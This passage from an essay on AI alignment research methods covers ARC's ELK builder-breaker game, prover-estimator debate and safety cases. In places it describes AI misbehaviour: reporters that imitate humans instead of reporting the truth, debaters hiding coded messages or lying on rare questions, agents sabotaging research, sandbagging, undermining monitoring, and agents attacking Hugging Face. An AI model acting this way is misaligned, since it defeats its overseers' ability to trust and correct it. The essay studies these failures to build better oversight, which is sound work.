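The new theorem may cover fewer solids, as it would after monster-barring. But its condition comes from the proof, so it helps explain why the formula holds, and anyone can check whether a solid meets it without first counting corners and edges.

The premises also explain the other rows. The small cube sits on a face that has become a ring, and a diagonal drawn across a ring adds an edge without dividing the face in two. The drilled cube has a tunnel, which lowers the total by 2, and two ring-shaped faces, which each raise it by 1, so it fits the formula only because the errors cancel. Mathematicians eventually found a relationship that covers all five solids:

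$$V - E + F = 2(s - t) + r$$

Here $s$ is the number of separate surfaces, $t$ the number of tunnels and $r$ the number of holes in faces. The theorem now covers the monsters.

### Changes that predict and changes that rescue

When Lakatos turned to science, he argued that philosophers should judge a series of theories rather than one theory at a time. He called such a series a research programme. Its theories share some central assumptions, and when a prediction fails, scientists keep those assumptions and change others. He thought this was often reasonable. If the earth goes round the sun, as Copernicus proposed in 1543, nearby stars should appear to shift during the year. Nobody detected the shift until 1838, long after astronomers had accepted his theory.

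A programme is progressive if each new theory predicts something that its predecessors and rivals don't, and some of those predictions come true. Newton's theory let Halley predict decades ahead when and where a comet would return. A programme is degenerating if its changes only explain away failures after the event. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose defenders had predicted that workers would become poorer and produced a theory of imperialism to explain why they hadn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on this account, a programme can make progress even if every theory in it is false. By the same standard, a series of ELK proposals could make progress even if every one of them is broken.

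Proposals on paper, however, don't make testable predictions like those about comets. Lakatos needed a different standard to judge the work of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set out to show how far evidence can support a scientific theory. Carnap solved some of the smaller problems this raised, which led to still smaller ones, and he ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos didn't mind if researchers solved a different problem from the one they started with, as long as it was at least as interesting, but he objected when they solved only problems they had created themselves along the way.

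For a builder, the closest equivalent to a surprising prediction is a result that the repair wasn't designed to produce. The repair might handle a test case that nobody had in mind, or reveal a condition that people can check.

### Three attempts to get better labels

Christiano and colleagues work through three strategies for giving the reporter better training data, each meant to answer the counterexample that defeated the one before. The first responds to the human simulator, which fits the data because people produce the labels by watching videos.

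In the first repair, a trusted person operates the SmartVault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the video. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9. An observer looks for signs of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds none, and concludes the camera is working. A reporter that simulates this observer now gets a training case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

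The breaker answers with a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all hundred. More precisely, this reporter reasons as well as it can using human concepts. It misses the operator's trick only when the predictor has missed it too. In those cases the direct translator is also wrong, so no training case favours the direct translator any more. Later, the SmartVault's AI finds an attack that uses transistors to corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. No human understands the physics involved, so the reporter's answer is that the diamond is safe.

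The second repair is to have AI assistants teach people new things about the world. Nobody knows how to guarantee that such assistants would be honest, but Christiano and colleagues assume they are. An operator who has learned about the transistors can stage that attack and label it correctly, while a simulated person with only today's knowledge would mislabel it.

The breaker answered this proposal with the protein-folding argument that teaching people everything the predictor knows might take too much computation. The bad reporter now simulates someone who has learned as much as a competitive budget allows.

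The third repair, imitative generalization, lets people use gradient descent too, so they no longer lag behind because of slow science. It fails because, as Christiano had already found, the best model may contain nothing a person would recognise as a diamond. Or the model may use the word "diamond" to refer to something else, which is worse if nobody notices. In either case, the person can't label the videos reliably.

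Christiano and colleagues don't think this settles the question. They imagine that aliens are running our universe as a simulation and give us its code and the program that turns the simulation into video. Discovering the rules unaided might have taken humanity tens of thousands of years, but with the code, people might match it to everyday objects in a few years. The right match might be obvious once someone found it.

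They want more than "might", though. They want a description of how people would recognise the right match for any model the breaker proposes, even if the process would take too long in practice. They don't have one, and they admit that this brings them back to "square one", where a person has a model that predicts well but no reliable way to question it.

### What the failures had in common

Let $K_P$ be everything the predictor knows that bears on the diamond, and let $K_i$ be what the people labelling the data know after repair $i$. A reporter that simulates those people as well as it can fits the training data, but it can go wrong whenever the answer depends on something in

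$$K_P \setminus K_i$$

that is, something the predictor knows and the people don't. The opening proposal relied on there being nothing of that kind. The first two repairs make $K_i$ larger, but neither gives any reason to think it will catch up with $K_P$. The third comes closest to closing the gap, and in doing so it exposes another premise, that people who have learned what the predictor knows can still put it in terms of diamonds and thieves.

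The builder responded to the human simulator by trying to make the missing premise true, which is why researchers learned more from the later failures than from the first. The monster-barring reply would have been to declare that ELK covers only tampering that people can detect, which would have saved the opening proposal but removed the reason for wanting a reporter. After two of those later failures, a breaker could guess how to attack the next source of labels, by simulating whoever supplies them. The third repair was more of an advance than the second because breaking it required a different attack, even though it relies on a more speculative method.

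Christiano and colleagues concluded that better data would not be enough and that the loss would have to depend on how the reporter computes its answers. In place of $L(R)$, the loss on the training answers, developers would minimise

$$L(R) + \lambda\,\Omega(R)$$

where $\Omega(R)$ is a penalty based on the reporter's parameters or its computation, and $\lambda$ controls how much the penalty matters. If both reporters fit the labels perfectly, the penalty decides between them.

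This conclusion rests on a general argument as well as the three examples. Labels have to come from some process, and a reporter that imitates that process well enough will fit them. A clever dataset could still help by making imitation so laborious that training favours the direct translator, but the developers would then be relying on how much computation imitation takes, and not only on the answers. Christiano and colleagues also helped the data strategies by assuming that every other problem with AI assistants and imitative generalization could be solved. Their negative result would be much weaker if it depended on the assistants being dishonest.

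It is harder to say whether they had moved to a better problem. They now concentrated on ontology identification, their term for working out how a predictor's concepts correspond to human ones, but were unsure whether this was 50% of the remaining difficulty of ELK or 5%. They also distrusted research that assumes one part of ELK is solved in order to work on another, because the real difficulty might lie between the two.

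### A premise about timing

The proposals for $\Omega$ show the difference between a patch and a discovery more clearly, because each one depends on a fairly definite premise.

One proposal penalises a reporter for using late steps of the predictor's computation. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen tears long after the thief has left. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond. The human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen will tear on camera, since that determines what a person would believe. Penalising late steps should therefore favour the direct translator.

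The breaker imagines a more careful thief, who tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the thief controls the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A reporter can save time by stopping and reporting that the diamond is safe as soon as it can show either that it is safe or that people will believe it is.

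The builder had assumed that the predictor always works out what is true before it works out what people will believe. Excluding thieves who tamper in advance would be a patch, since the only reason to exclude them is that they cause trouble for the proposal. Stating the assumption is more useful, even though the proposal still fails, because researchers can then ask when the assumption holds and whether developers could train the predictor to satisfy it.

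The discovery also became the fifth feature on ARC's contest list, and ARC's researcher relied on it to sketch a counterexample to one entrant's fifth submission, which had a quite different design. If a premise applies to proposals nobody had thought of when the breaker found it, that is some evidence of understanding.

### ARC's case that it was making progress

By the end of 2021, none of the approaches worked in the worst case. Christiano and colleagues still claimed progress because they thought their techniques had exposed weaknesses in the central counterexample. At first they had thought the "hard core" of ELK was finding any loss function that gave the direct translator a lower loss than the human simulator. Several techniques now seemed to do this in the simplest version of the problem. They were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty, rather than "a slew of technical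 difficulties with particular approaches".

Christiano and colleagues' best examples were penalties that forced the breaker to make definite assumptions. A human simulator has to reason through the human's whole model of the world to answer even one question, while the direct translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. A penalty on computation therefore favours the direct translator unless the reasoning needed during training is fairly easy, so the breaker's counterexample has to assume that it is. Adding impossible problems to the training data, such as decrypting a message, wouldn't help the builder, because neither reporter could solve them. The builder needs problems that are hard for the simulator and easy for the translator. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that such a dataset exists, and they thought this counterexample left far more hope than the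 earlier ones.

Another penalty targets human simulators, which need only the video from the predictor and so would work with almost any predictor. A direct translator might check whether the 38th and 187th nodes of a particular Bayes net have the same value, and it would produce gibberish with a different net. The builder can therefore penalise a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. The breaker replies with a human simulator that has memorised a description of its own predictor and is designed to answer nonsense with any other. This adds little to the reporter's complexity only if the description is short.

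The breaker now needs a predictor that is both enormous, to defeat a penalty on complicated reporters, and simple to describe. A model of low-level physics can be both, because it may contain a vast number of atoms that all obey the same few laws. The Game of Life example in the ELK report's appendix shows this in detail.

A good way to test the claim that only technical difficulties remained is to check whether the breaker's assumptions can all be true together. If they conflict, the builder can combine penalties until no possible world defeats them all. If they are compatible, the difficulties may not be as separate as they look. These two assumptions were compatible, and ARC's contest soon put nine such difficulties in a single world. This doesn't refute the claim, but it makes the claim less convincing than it was when each penalty had its own counterexample.

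The claim was also hard to disprove. Christiano and colleagues would have counted a solution as progress, and they wrote that a counterexample which cleanly captured a fundamental difficulty would be major progress too. They also counted a long list of technical difficulties as encouraging. Each judgement is reasonable on its own, but together they leave few outcomes that would have counted against the claim. Carnap's programme also kept running into technical difficulties, and he solved some of them. A combination of partial fixes that solved a case none of them could solve alone would have distinguished ARC's position from his, but in 2021 ARC had only suggestions for how to find one.

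### When people could disagree about what the model knew

Every approach Christiano and colleagues knew of still failed in clear cases, and they would count it as significant progress once people could even debate the question "did the AI really know?"

They list signs of knowledge for a breaker to look for instead of defining knowledge formally. For example, some feature of the model's computation should reliably track whether the diamond is there, and the model should be getting a lower loss because of it. A case about miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease, wouldn't count. If people asked an AI that knows about viruses whether there was miasma at a party where ten guests fell ill, it might give a strange answer, but the people's idea of miasma isn't clear enough to make that answer plainly wrong.

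Christiano and colleagues excluded such cases before anyone had a proposal to rescue, and for an independent reason, though the exclusion looks a little like monster-barring. They reasoned that if AI systems keep people safe, people can settle the harder questions later, and that something has already gone wrong by the time it is unclear whether anyone is alive and healthy. A builder who calls the theft of a diamond a borderline case only after losing a round over it can't justify the exclusion in the same way.

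The marker is a good one because ARC set it in advance and anyone could see that nobody had reached it. But it could be reached without progress if predictors became so strange that people no longer agreed on what they know, even about a stolen diamond. Progress would mean that a reporter answers every clear question correctly, so that only doubtful cases remain. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers would have to keep the old, clear cases as fixed tests and try every new proposal on them.

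### The players grade themselves

ARC's researchers chose the problem, wrote most of the proposals, found the counterexamples, and decided whether the work was progress. With all four roles, they could easily have been too generous to their own work.

An admiring review of Christiano's methodology post raises part of this worry. The reviewer writes that many of the examples are technical, but that decisions about whether a failure story is plausible, an algorithm is precise enough, or an approach is sufficiently doomed are "all judgment calls". The reviewer was also unsure about the first step, giving people AI assistants, because it may assume that developers can already build aligned ones.

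Christiano and colleagues share some of the concern. They think it is very hard to make solid progress in theory without proofs, experiments or some substitute for them, and they want the game to be that substitute. They answer sceptics by pointing to the rule that players must be able to make a strategy or counterexample precise on demand. They say this rule is why they rarely get stuck on whether a counterexample "really defeats a strategy".

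This answers one part of the objection well. The check can go against the person making it, as it did with Christiano's story about a model made of atoms. But even a completely precise story can be far-fetched, and more detail can't settle whether its round was an advance. The players also decide for themselves when more detail is necessary, so an assumption they all share may never come up. They acknowledge that "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment" on whether a model really knew something.

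Christiano compares this stage with the beginnings of cryptography, when researchers told informal stories about how someone might learn something about a secret. Those stories gradually became exact definitions that other people could use without asking the original researchers. If ELK developed in the same way, the objection would be much weaker. By 2021 it hadn't, and the authors didn't expect a formal definition of the problem until someone solved it.

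Using a philosopher's criteria doesn't remove the need for judgement either. In 1974 Urbach, a follower whom Lakatos helped and encouraged, argued that attempts to explain differences between groups' IQ scores by their environments were a degenerating programme. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Flynn showed thirteen years later that later generations had scored far higher than earlier ones in the same populations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead. Lakatos's theory allows for such recoveries, so a verdict of "patch" or "advance" should be dated and open to revision.

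### Questions to ask about a repair

- Which premise did the last counterexample break, and does the repair make that premise true or merely exclude the case?
- Can the breaker win again with a slightly better version of the same bad reporter, such as an observer who checks all hundred vulnerabilities?
- Does the repair handle any case that the builder wasn't thinking of, or reveal a condition that someone could test?
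- Can the assumptions behind all the remaining counterexamples be true in one world?
- If the builder is now working on a different problem, how much of the original one would its solution settle?
- Before the round began, did anyone write down a result that would have counted as no progress?
- Has someone who took no part in the round worked through the details and reached the same verdict?

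## What a builder can offer when proof is out of reach

In 2021, Christiano hoped for both years of failed attacks on a method and convincing arguments that it is safe. The builder has to supply the arguments. A reader of his methodology post objected that rejecting algorithms quickly on paper doesn't lead to a claim about *every* plausible failure story, which presumably takes an understanding of how the method behaves. Christiano replied that researchers can work quickly until they find an algorithm for which they can't think of a failure story, which he thought was a long way off. Then "the game kind of flips around", and they look for a reason why nobody could tell one.

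Until then, a builder can wait for a specific objection and answer it. Afterwards, the builder has to give a general argument first, one that also covers test cases nobody has thought of, and the breaker looks for a flaw in it. Christiano thought this might produce a strong argument for the method's security. If it didn't, researchers would have to keep working on one side or the other, and by then they should give applied work higher priority. Nancy Lynch, a computer scientist known for proving that certain tasks are impossible for networks of computers, worked similarly. She and her colleagues tried to prove a task impossible until they got stuck, then looked for an algorithm that could do it, in case it was possible.

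### From stories to a definition

Early cryptographers told stories in which an eavesdropper recovered a whole message, recovered one word of it, or just noticed that someone had sent the same message twice. A designer who blocks one of these still has to worry about the next. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali replaced the stories with a definition, now called semantic security. An encryption scheme is semantically secure if seeing the encrypted form of a message barely improves what an eavesdropper can feasibly work out about the message.

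An equivalent definition takes the form of a game. An attacker chooses two messages of the same length, $m_0$ and $m_1$. Someone flips a fair coin to choose $b$, which is 0 or 1, and gives the attacker the encryption of $m_b$. The attacker makes a guess $b'$. The scheme is secure if, for every attacker with a feasible amount of computation, the advantage over blind guessing is negligible:

$$\left|\Pr[b' = b] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \approx 0$$

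A security definition can cover failures that nobody has imagined. In cryptography, one such definition requires that an attacker who knows two messages can't tell which of them was encrypted. Anybody can encrypt with a public-key scheme, so if the scheme always encrypts a given message in the same way, the attacker can encrypt both messages and see which result matches. Every such scheme therefore fails the definition, including those nobody has invented yet.

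The definition also gave the builder something to prove. Goldwasser and Micali showed that any breaker who could win this game against their scheme could use the same method to solve a problem in number theory that mathematicians believe is hard. Their proof of security therefore depends on that problem actually being hard.

The breaker can also argue that the game is the wrong one. A one-time pad, which combines each bit of a message with a random secret bit, hides the message perfectly. But an attacker who flips the first bit of an encrypted eight-bit amount can turn a payment of $1 into one of $129 without learning either figure. Semantic security covers eavesdropping but not tampering, so cryptographers needed stronger definitions for attackers who interfere with messages.

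ELK has no such definition yet, though ARC later began to state parts of its research as formal conjectures. One obstacle is defining "know". Goldwasser and Micali had a similar problem with "learn", and solved it by defining what an eavesdropper could *compute*. Perhaps someone will define a model's knowledge by what the model can do. For now, a builder can't show that the failure stories told so far represent all the others.

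### Debates about questions too big to check

Researchers working on AI debate have proved theorems. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Two AI systems argue, and a human decides who won. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one system writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes a single step, which calls a library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is installed, and a person can check that without understanding the rest of the code.

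The 2018 theorem showed that a judge with limited computation could decide much harder questions by watching such a debate, if both debaters had unlimited computation. Real debaters have limited computation, which gave breakers an obvious objection.

In 2020, after experiments in which people played the debaters, Beth Barnes and Christiano described the resulting failure, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater breaks a claim into many parts so that neither debater can find the one that is false. The honest debater knows the argument contains a mistake but loses because they can't point to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that this arose naturally in the earlier experiments, so training may well lead to it too.

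They use prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose that Alice, one of the AI systems, claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly learn from the Miller–Rabin test that she is wrong, but not what the factors are. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Bob, her opponent, picks a range, and she divides it into ten smaller ones. To catch her, Bob must pick the right range every time, which amounts to factoring the number. RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, depends on nobody being able to do that.

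Here someone could show the judge the Miller–Rabin test. On messier questions, the debaters may have good reasons to think an argument is wrong but nothing as decisive to show.

This counterexample is much firmer than most of those in ELK. It depends on an assumption about computation, but cryptographers have been trying to refute that assumption for decades, and it is clear exactly which premise of the 2018 theorem the counterexample challenges.

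Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras answered it in 2024 by removing the step-by-step narrowing. The debater making a claim had to write out the entire argument in a form people could judge. An honest debater could then win efficiently. But a system that changed a program would have to document why every piece of the code works, and avoiding that was part of the original proposal's appeal.

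### Betting on where the mistake is

In their next protocol, prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice (the prover) breaks her claim into parts, and Bob (the estimator) estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice then chooses which part to examine next and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. In the last round, a human judges the remaining part. In earlier rounds, no human verdict settles the bet, so the protocol uses Bob's probabilities for the next set of smaller parts. If they are inconsistent with his previous estimate, Alice can profit from the difference.

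Suppose Bob assigns probability $p$ to a part and Alice bets that $p$ is too low. Ignoring how the protocol weights the rounds, she gains $1-p$ if the part is true and loses $p$ if it is false.

Return to the number that isn't prime. Bob knows that one of the ten ranges contains a factor but not which, so he gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know either. If the human could check her chosen range directly, her average gain from betting that 90% is too low would be

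$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

Betting that it is too high also gains her nothing on average. Hiding the flaw from Bob doesn't help her, because she has also hidden it from herself. Bob can still claim that the main claim is false, because he gives probabilities for combinations of answers and can say that exactly one of the ten is wrong.

Now suppose the number is prime, and a dishonest Bob gives the same answers. None of the ranges contains a factor, so Alice gains 0.1 whichever she chooses. But Bob was completely wrong about the main claim and is penalized for only a tenth of that error. If each range has ten parts of its own, he can spread the error again and reduce the penalty to about a hundredth. A true argument can therefore fail when its conclusion depends on every one of many parts.

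This is why the protocol needs an assumption that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. An argument is $\rho$-stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a much larger doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \leq \rho\,\varepsilon$$

When a claim requires ten ranges to all be free of factors, $\rho = 10$. Evidence that accumulates does better, because it gives a lower $\rho$. Suppose 8 of 12 studies support a drug, and the claim is that most of them do. At least two of the eight would have to be wrong to overturn the claim. If someone reverses two of the eight at random, the conclusion always changes, and each of the eight has a one-in-four chance of being reversed, so $\rho = 4$. If the conclusion had needed all 12 studies to be right, $\rho$ would be 12.

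Over several rounds, this makes a large difference. In an ordinary debate with five rounds and 12 parts per round, a Bob who picks parts at random will find a single hidden flaw about once in 250,000 debates. With $\rho = 4$, it takes on the order of $4^5$ debates, or about a thousand, for training to get a useful signal.

### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee has two parts. Suppose the debate has $d$ levels and Alice can break a question into stable parts that she can answer correctly. Then, by being honest, she can earn an average payoff of at least

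$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

however powerful or dishonest Bob is. The other part limits what she can earn by being wrong. For any strategy of Alice's there is a strategy for Bob, needing only a limited amount of extra computation, that keeps her average payoff below

$$\frac{c}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

where $c$ is the share of questions she answers correctly and $\eta$ is a margin that Bob can reduce by doing more work. If $\eta$ is small enough, an Alice who is right 80% of the time earns noticeably less than one who is always right. Developers can therefore look at her average payoff to judge whether training has worked.

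In the first ELK proposal, an honest reporter and a human simulator could have the same loss. Here the honest strategy scores higher.

The second part of the guarantee doesn't require stability. If Alice can find only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects her even when she is right, but Bob can still defeat her when she is wrong. So a breaker who finds an important question with no stable argument has shown that the method is less useful, not that it is dangerous. Mathematical proofs may often be unstable, because a single wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts and using debate only for claims that depend on uncertain evidence.

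An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. The definition limited changes in the probability of each part *given* the answers to others, when it should have limited changes in the probability of each part taken alone. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and joined the revised paper, dated July 2026, as authors. In the acknowledgements, the authors also credit Lean, a proof-checking program, with rejecting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions.

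A mistake in the main theorem is embarrassing, but critics could find the faulty definition and prove that another one worked, which shows the advantage of having a theorem. Unlike Christiano's repaired story about a model made of atoms, the repaired theorem is as precise as the original, so the next critic has just as much to check.

### What is left to attack

A breaker now has a shorter list of targets, though it isn't an easy list for the builder.

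| What the builder relies on | What a breaker might show | What would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Alice can find a stable argument | Important questions depend on long chains of necessary steps | Usefulness |
| People judge the smallest parts correctly | People make the same mistake again and again | Safety |
| Training gets close to the best strategies | Bob never becomes good enough at estimating | Safety |
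| Bob's extra computation is affordable | The amount is enormous in practice | Competitiveness |
| Being right on average is enough | The errors fall on the dangerous questions | Safety |

The cost deserves more attention than the word "efficient" suggests. The paper's bound on the size of Bob's strategy grows in proportion to

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}$$

where $q$ is the number of parts in each round and $n$ is the length of the question. For two parts, $q\,2^{3q}$ is 128. For ten, it is about 11 billion. The theorem treats $q$ as a fixed constant, so this doesn't affect how the cost grows with longer questions. But the protocol saves the most when $\rho$ is much smaller than $q$, which can only happen when $q$ is fairly large. The margin $\eta$ adds to the problem. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, honest answers may earn as little as $1/4096$, so $\eta$ has to be smaller still,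 and Bob's cost rises with the square of $1/\eta$.

This is only an upper limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't know how much computation is necessary, and a cleverer Bob may need far less. They recommend that experimenters borrow the protocol's general features, such as having one side express uncertainty instead of hunting for the flaw. That is sensible, but the guarantee may not hold for a simplified version.

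The proof also doesn't provide a way to train Bob. It shows that a good enough Bob exists by constructing him with a procedure that repeatedly compares his probabilities with the true answers, which nobody has. Gradient descent still has to find something close to him, and a breaker can question whether it will. This worry is milder than the corresponding one in ELK, because a better Bob at least scores better.

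A guarantee of only average performance is a more serious limitation for anyone worried about egregious misalignment. A companion theorem describes a stable outcome of training in which Alice answers correctly with probability above $1 - 5\varepsilon$, or more than 95% when $\varepsilon = 1\%$, provided that suitable arguments exist for all but a very small share of questions. But the guarantee applies to questions drawn from a particular distribution, and doesn't specify which questions she gets wrong. An AI system could satisfy it and still deceive its developers on the rare questions where deception would benefit the system. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that an average-case analysis is necessary here, and regard making that precise as an open problem. If they are right, a builder can't meet ARC's worst-case rule this way.

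They also list the possibility that debaters hide information in their subclaims, much as an ELK reporter could send coded messages to a second AI.

The debate theorem also doesn't rule out Christiano's old failure story for AI assistants, in which nobody can divide the search for a good model of the world into manageable pieces. The theorem covers only questions that the debaters can keep dividing until people can judge each part. In this setting an AI "knows" something if it can correctly answer every question in the breakdown, which is the kind of definition ELK lacks. But people answer the smallest questions, so the definition can't help with facts that people are unable to judge even one piece at a time. A builder who wants to use debate for the SmartVault still has to show that people can judge, at least piece by piece, whether the diamond is still there.

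In 2021 Christiano said he would be thrilled if an alignment method came to depend on clearly defined, measurable quantities. Stability might become such a quantity for some kinds of question, but researchers still need to find out when real arguments are stable.

### An argument about one system

A developer deciding whether to use a particular AI system needs more than a theorem about debate. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers combine the evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. "Acceptably" and "in a given context" make this claim much narrower than the builder's claim in ELK, which covers every plausible situation.

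Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show where a theorem would fit. They consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developers train the agent through debate and keep training it after deployment. Their argument depends on four claims:

1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
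3. The agent won't become much less honest during deployment.
4. The place where it works can tolerate some errors.

The prover-estimator theorem mainly supports the second claim. Developers would need experiments or other evidence for the first and third. The fourth lets them use an average-case guarantee, but only where no single wrong answer can do too much damage. If the agent's reports help decide whether a more powerful model is safe to train, one well-chosen lie might do that much damage. Buhl and colleagues call their work a sketch and identify the research problems that stand between it and a compelling case. Irving, who worked on both papers, and his co-authors say the full safety case has "a lot more holes to fill".

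A safety case's author has to state which evidence supports which claim, so a breaker can at least see which claim each flaw is in. This should spare breakers a problem from the ELK game, where players often had to work out what a proposal was before they could attack it.

### Counting the doubts

Engineers call a specific reason to doubt a safety case a defeater. John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute built a method around these, called eliminative argumentation. Instead of piling up evidence that a system is safe, the developer lists the reasons why the argument might be wrong and tries to remove them one by one. A doubt can concern the claim itself, the evidence for it, or the step from one to the other. For the SmartVault's reporter, the list might include these:

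| What the doubt concerns | Example | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | The reporter may have learned to simulate a human | A test on which the human simulator and the direct translator would answer differently |
| The evidence | The people who labelled the test videos may have missed some thefts | A second check by people who inspected the vault in person |
| The step between them | The reporter passed on simple plans, but the vault will use complicated ones | Tests on complicated plans whose outcomes people can confirm another way |

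The last kind of objection is new to anyone used to the builder-breaker game. A critic can raise it by showing that the tests were too easy to support the conclusion, without describing a theft that the reporter would miss.

The method reports confidence as the number of doubts removed out of the number listed. A developer who has listed eight doubts and dealt with six would write "6 of 8". This records only progress through the list. It doesn't mean the system has a 75% chance of being safe, because either of the two remaining doubts might be fatal.

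Even as a record of progress, the count is flawed because it leaves out doubts that nobody has listed. Suppose developers have removed all eight doubts on their list, and a colleague then thinks of four more. Their score drops from 8 of 8 to 8 of 12, although the system is as safe as before and they understand it better. A less curious team that listed three doubts and removed them all would have a perfect score. Anyone can also change the score by splitting one doubt into several.

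Let $p_i$ be the probability that listed doubt $i$ is justified after all, and let $U$ be the probability that the system fails for some reason that isn't on the list. Then

$$P(\text{failure}) \leq \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i + U$$

Suppose a developer lists twenty doubts and reduces each to 0.1%, so that together they contribute at most 2%. If $U$ is 10%, the limit is 12%, and further work on the listed doubts can't bring it below 10%. Unseen flaws create the same obstacle for a proposal nobody has broken, and a team that cares about its score has a reason not to invite outsiders who might find them.

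The list is still useful if people read the individual doubts and ignore the total. It shows a breaker which doubts the developers have considered and what evidence they think settles each one. The breaker can then challenge that evidence or look for doubts the developers missed. If nobody has added a doubt for months, the reader should check who, if anyone, was looking for new ones.

### Safety cases for training runs

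By 2026, AI developers had practical reasons to want this kind of argument. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

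For a breaker, the most interesting part of the guidelines is the review of the training team's safety case. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜 (Bu Shuqing), someone else looks for holes in the argument, independently assesses the risk, and writes a dissent report. The training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to check the argument, and the company should have a plan to pause all affected training if someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security hole.

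This gives the breaker a formal job. The plan to pause is just as important, because it makes approval provisional. Researchers can reopen a proposal on paper whenever someone thinks of a new counterexample, but a training run continues unless somebody stops it.

The dissenter's independence is limited, though, because they work for the same company as the builder and may share its blind spots. Managers could test dissenters by planting flaws, as researchers could test breakers. The guidelines would give a dissenter some of the evidence they need. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a recommendation to store records of the agents' activity so that nobody can alter them. It also notes that the guidelines cover only training by reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company.

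OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model can move to the next stage of development or deployment. The company concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it shouldn't rely on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) alone to contain very capable models. It now bases its safety argument on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another can prevent or limit the harm.

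The obvious doubt here is that the layers could fail together. Suppose each of three layers has a 10% chance of failing to stop a dangerous action. If they fail independently, all three fail one time in a thousand. If half of each layer's failures come from one shared cause, such as a model that is much more capable than the designers expected, all three fail at least 5% of the time. The experiments on separately written software are a good reason to ask for evidence of independence instead of assuming it.

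Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that he didn't know whether the September guidelines would be enough, but that fully carrying them out would put developers "miles ahead" of where they were. Both judgments seem fair. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had warned that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities, and that developers and regulators needed to build the capacity to review safety cases. Requiring developers to write down their safety argument doesn't supply the missing techniques, but it can show that they are missing before training begins.

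### Who loses when nobody knows

In both the research game and a safety case, the builder defends a claim of safety. An ELK proposal stands until a breaker has a specific story of how it could fail, but a safety case fails if the developer has no good evidence, even if nobody can describe how the system would go wrong. The objection "You haven't shown that your monitoring would catch this" is therefore weak in the game but may be decisive in a review.

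Safety cases are more lenient about unlikely events than ARC's worst-case rule. In a safety case, a developer can argue that a failure is too improbable to matter or that its consequences would be tolerable. The builder can't make either argument under ARC's rule. The two standards suit different decisions, so it would be a mistake to approve a training run because a proposal had survived the game, or to drop a line of research because it couldn't yet support a safety case.

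Developers sometimes have to start from something close to the worst case. Anthropic's sketches of safety cases describe a model whose developers can't rule out that it could cause a catastrophe, deliberately underperform on tests, or undermine monitoring. The model may be unable to do any of this, but unless its developers can show that, they need an argument that would hold even if it could.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed applying the developer's burden across the industry. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They favour setting those levels with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, the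 company's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published figures for its own models, but they came from internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also doesn't specify how the limits would be enforced or what part governments would play.

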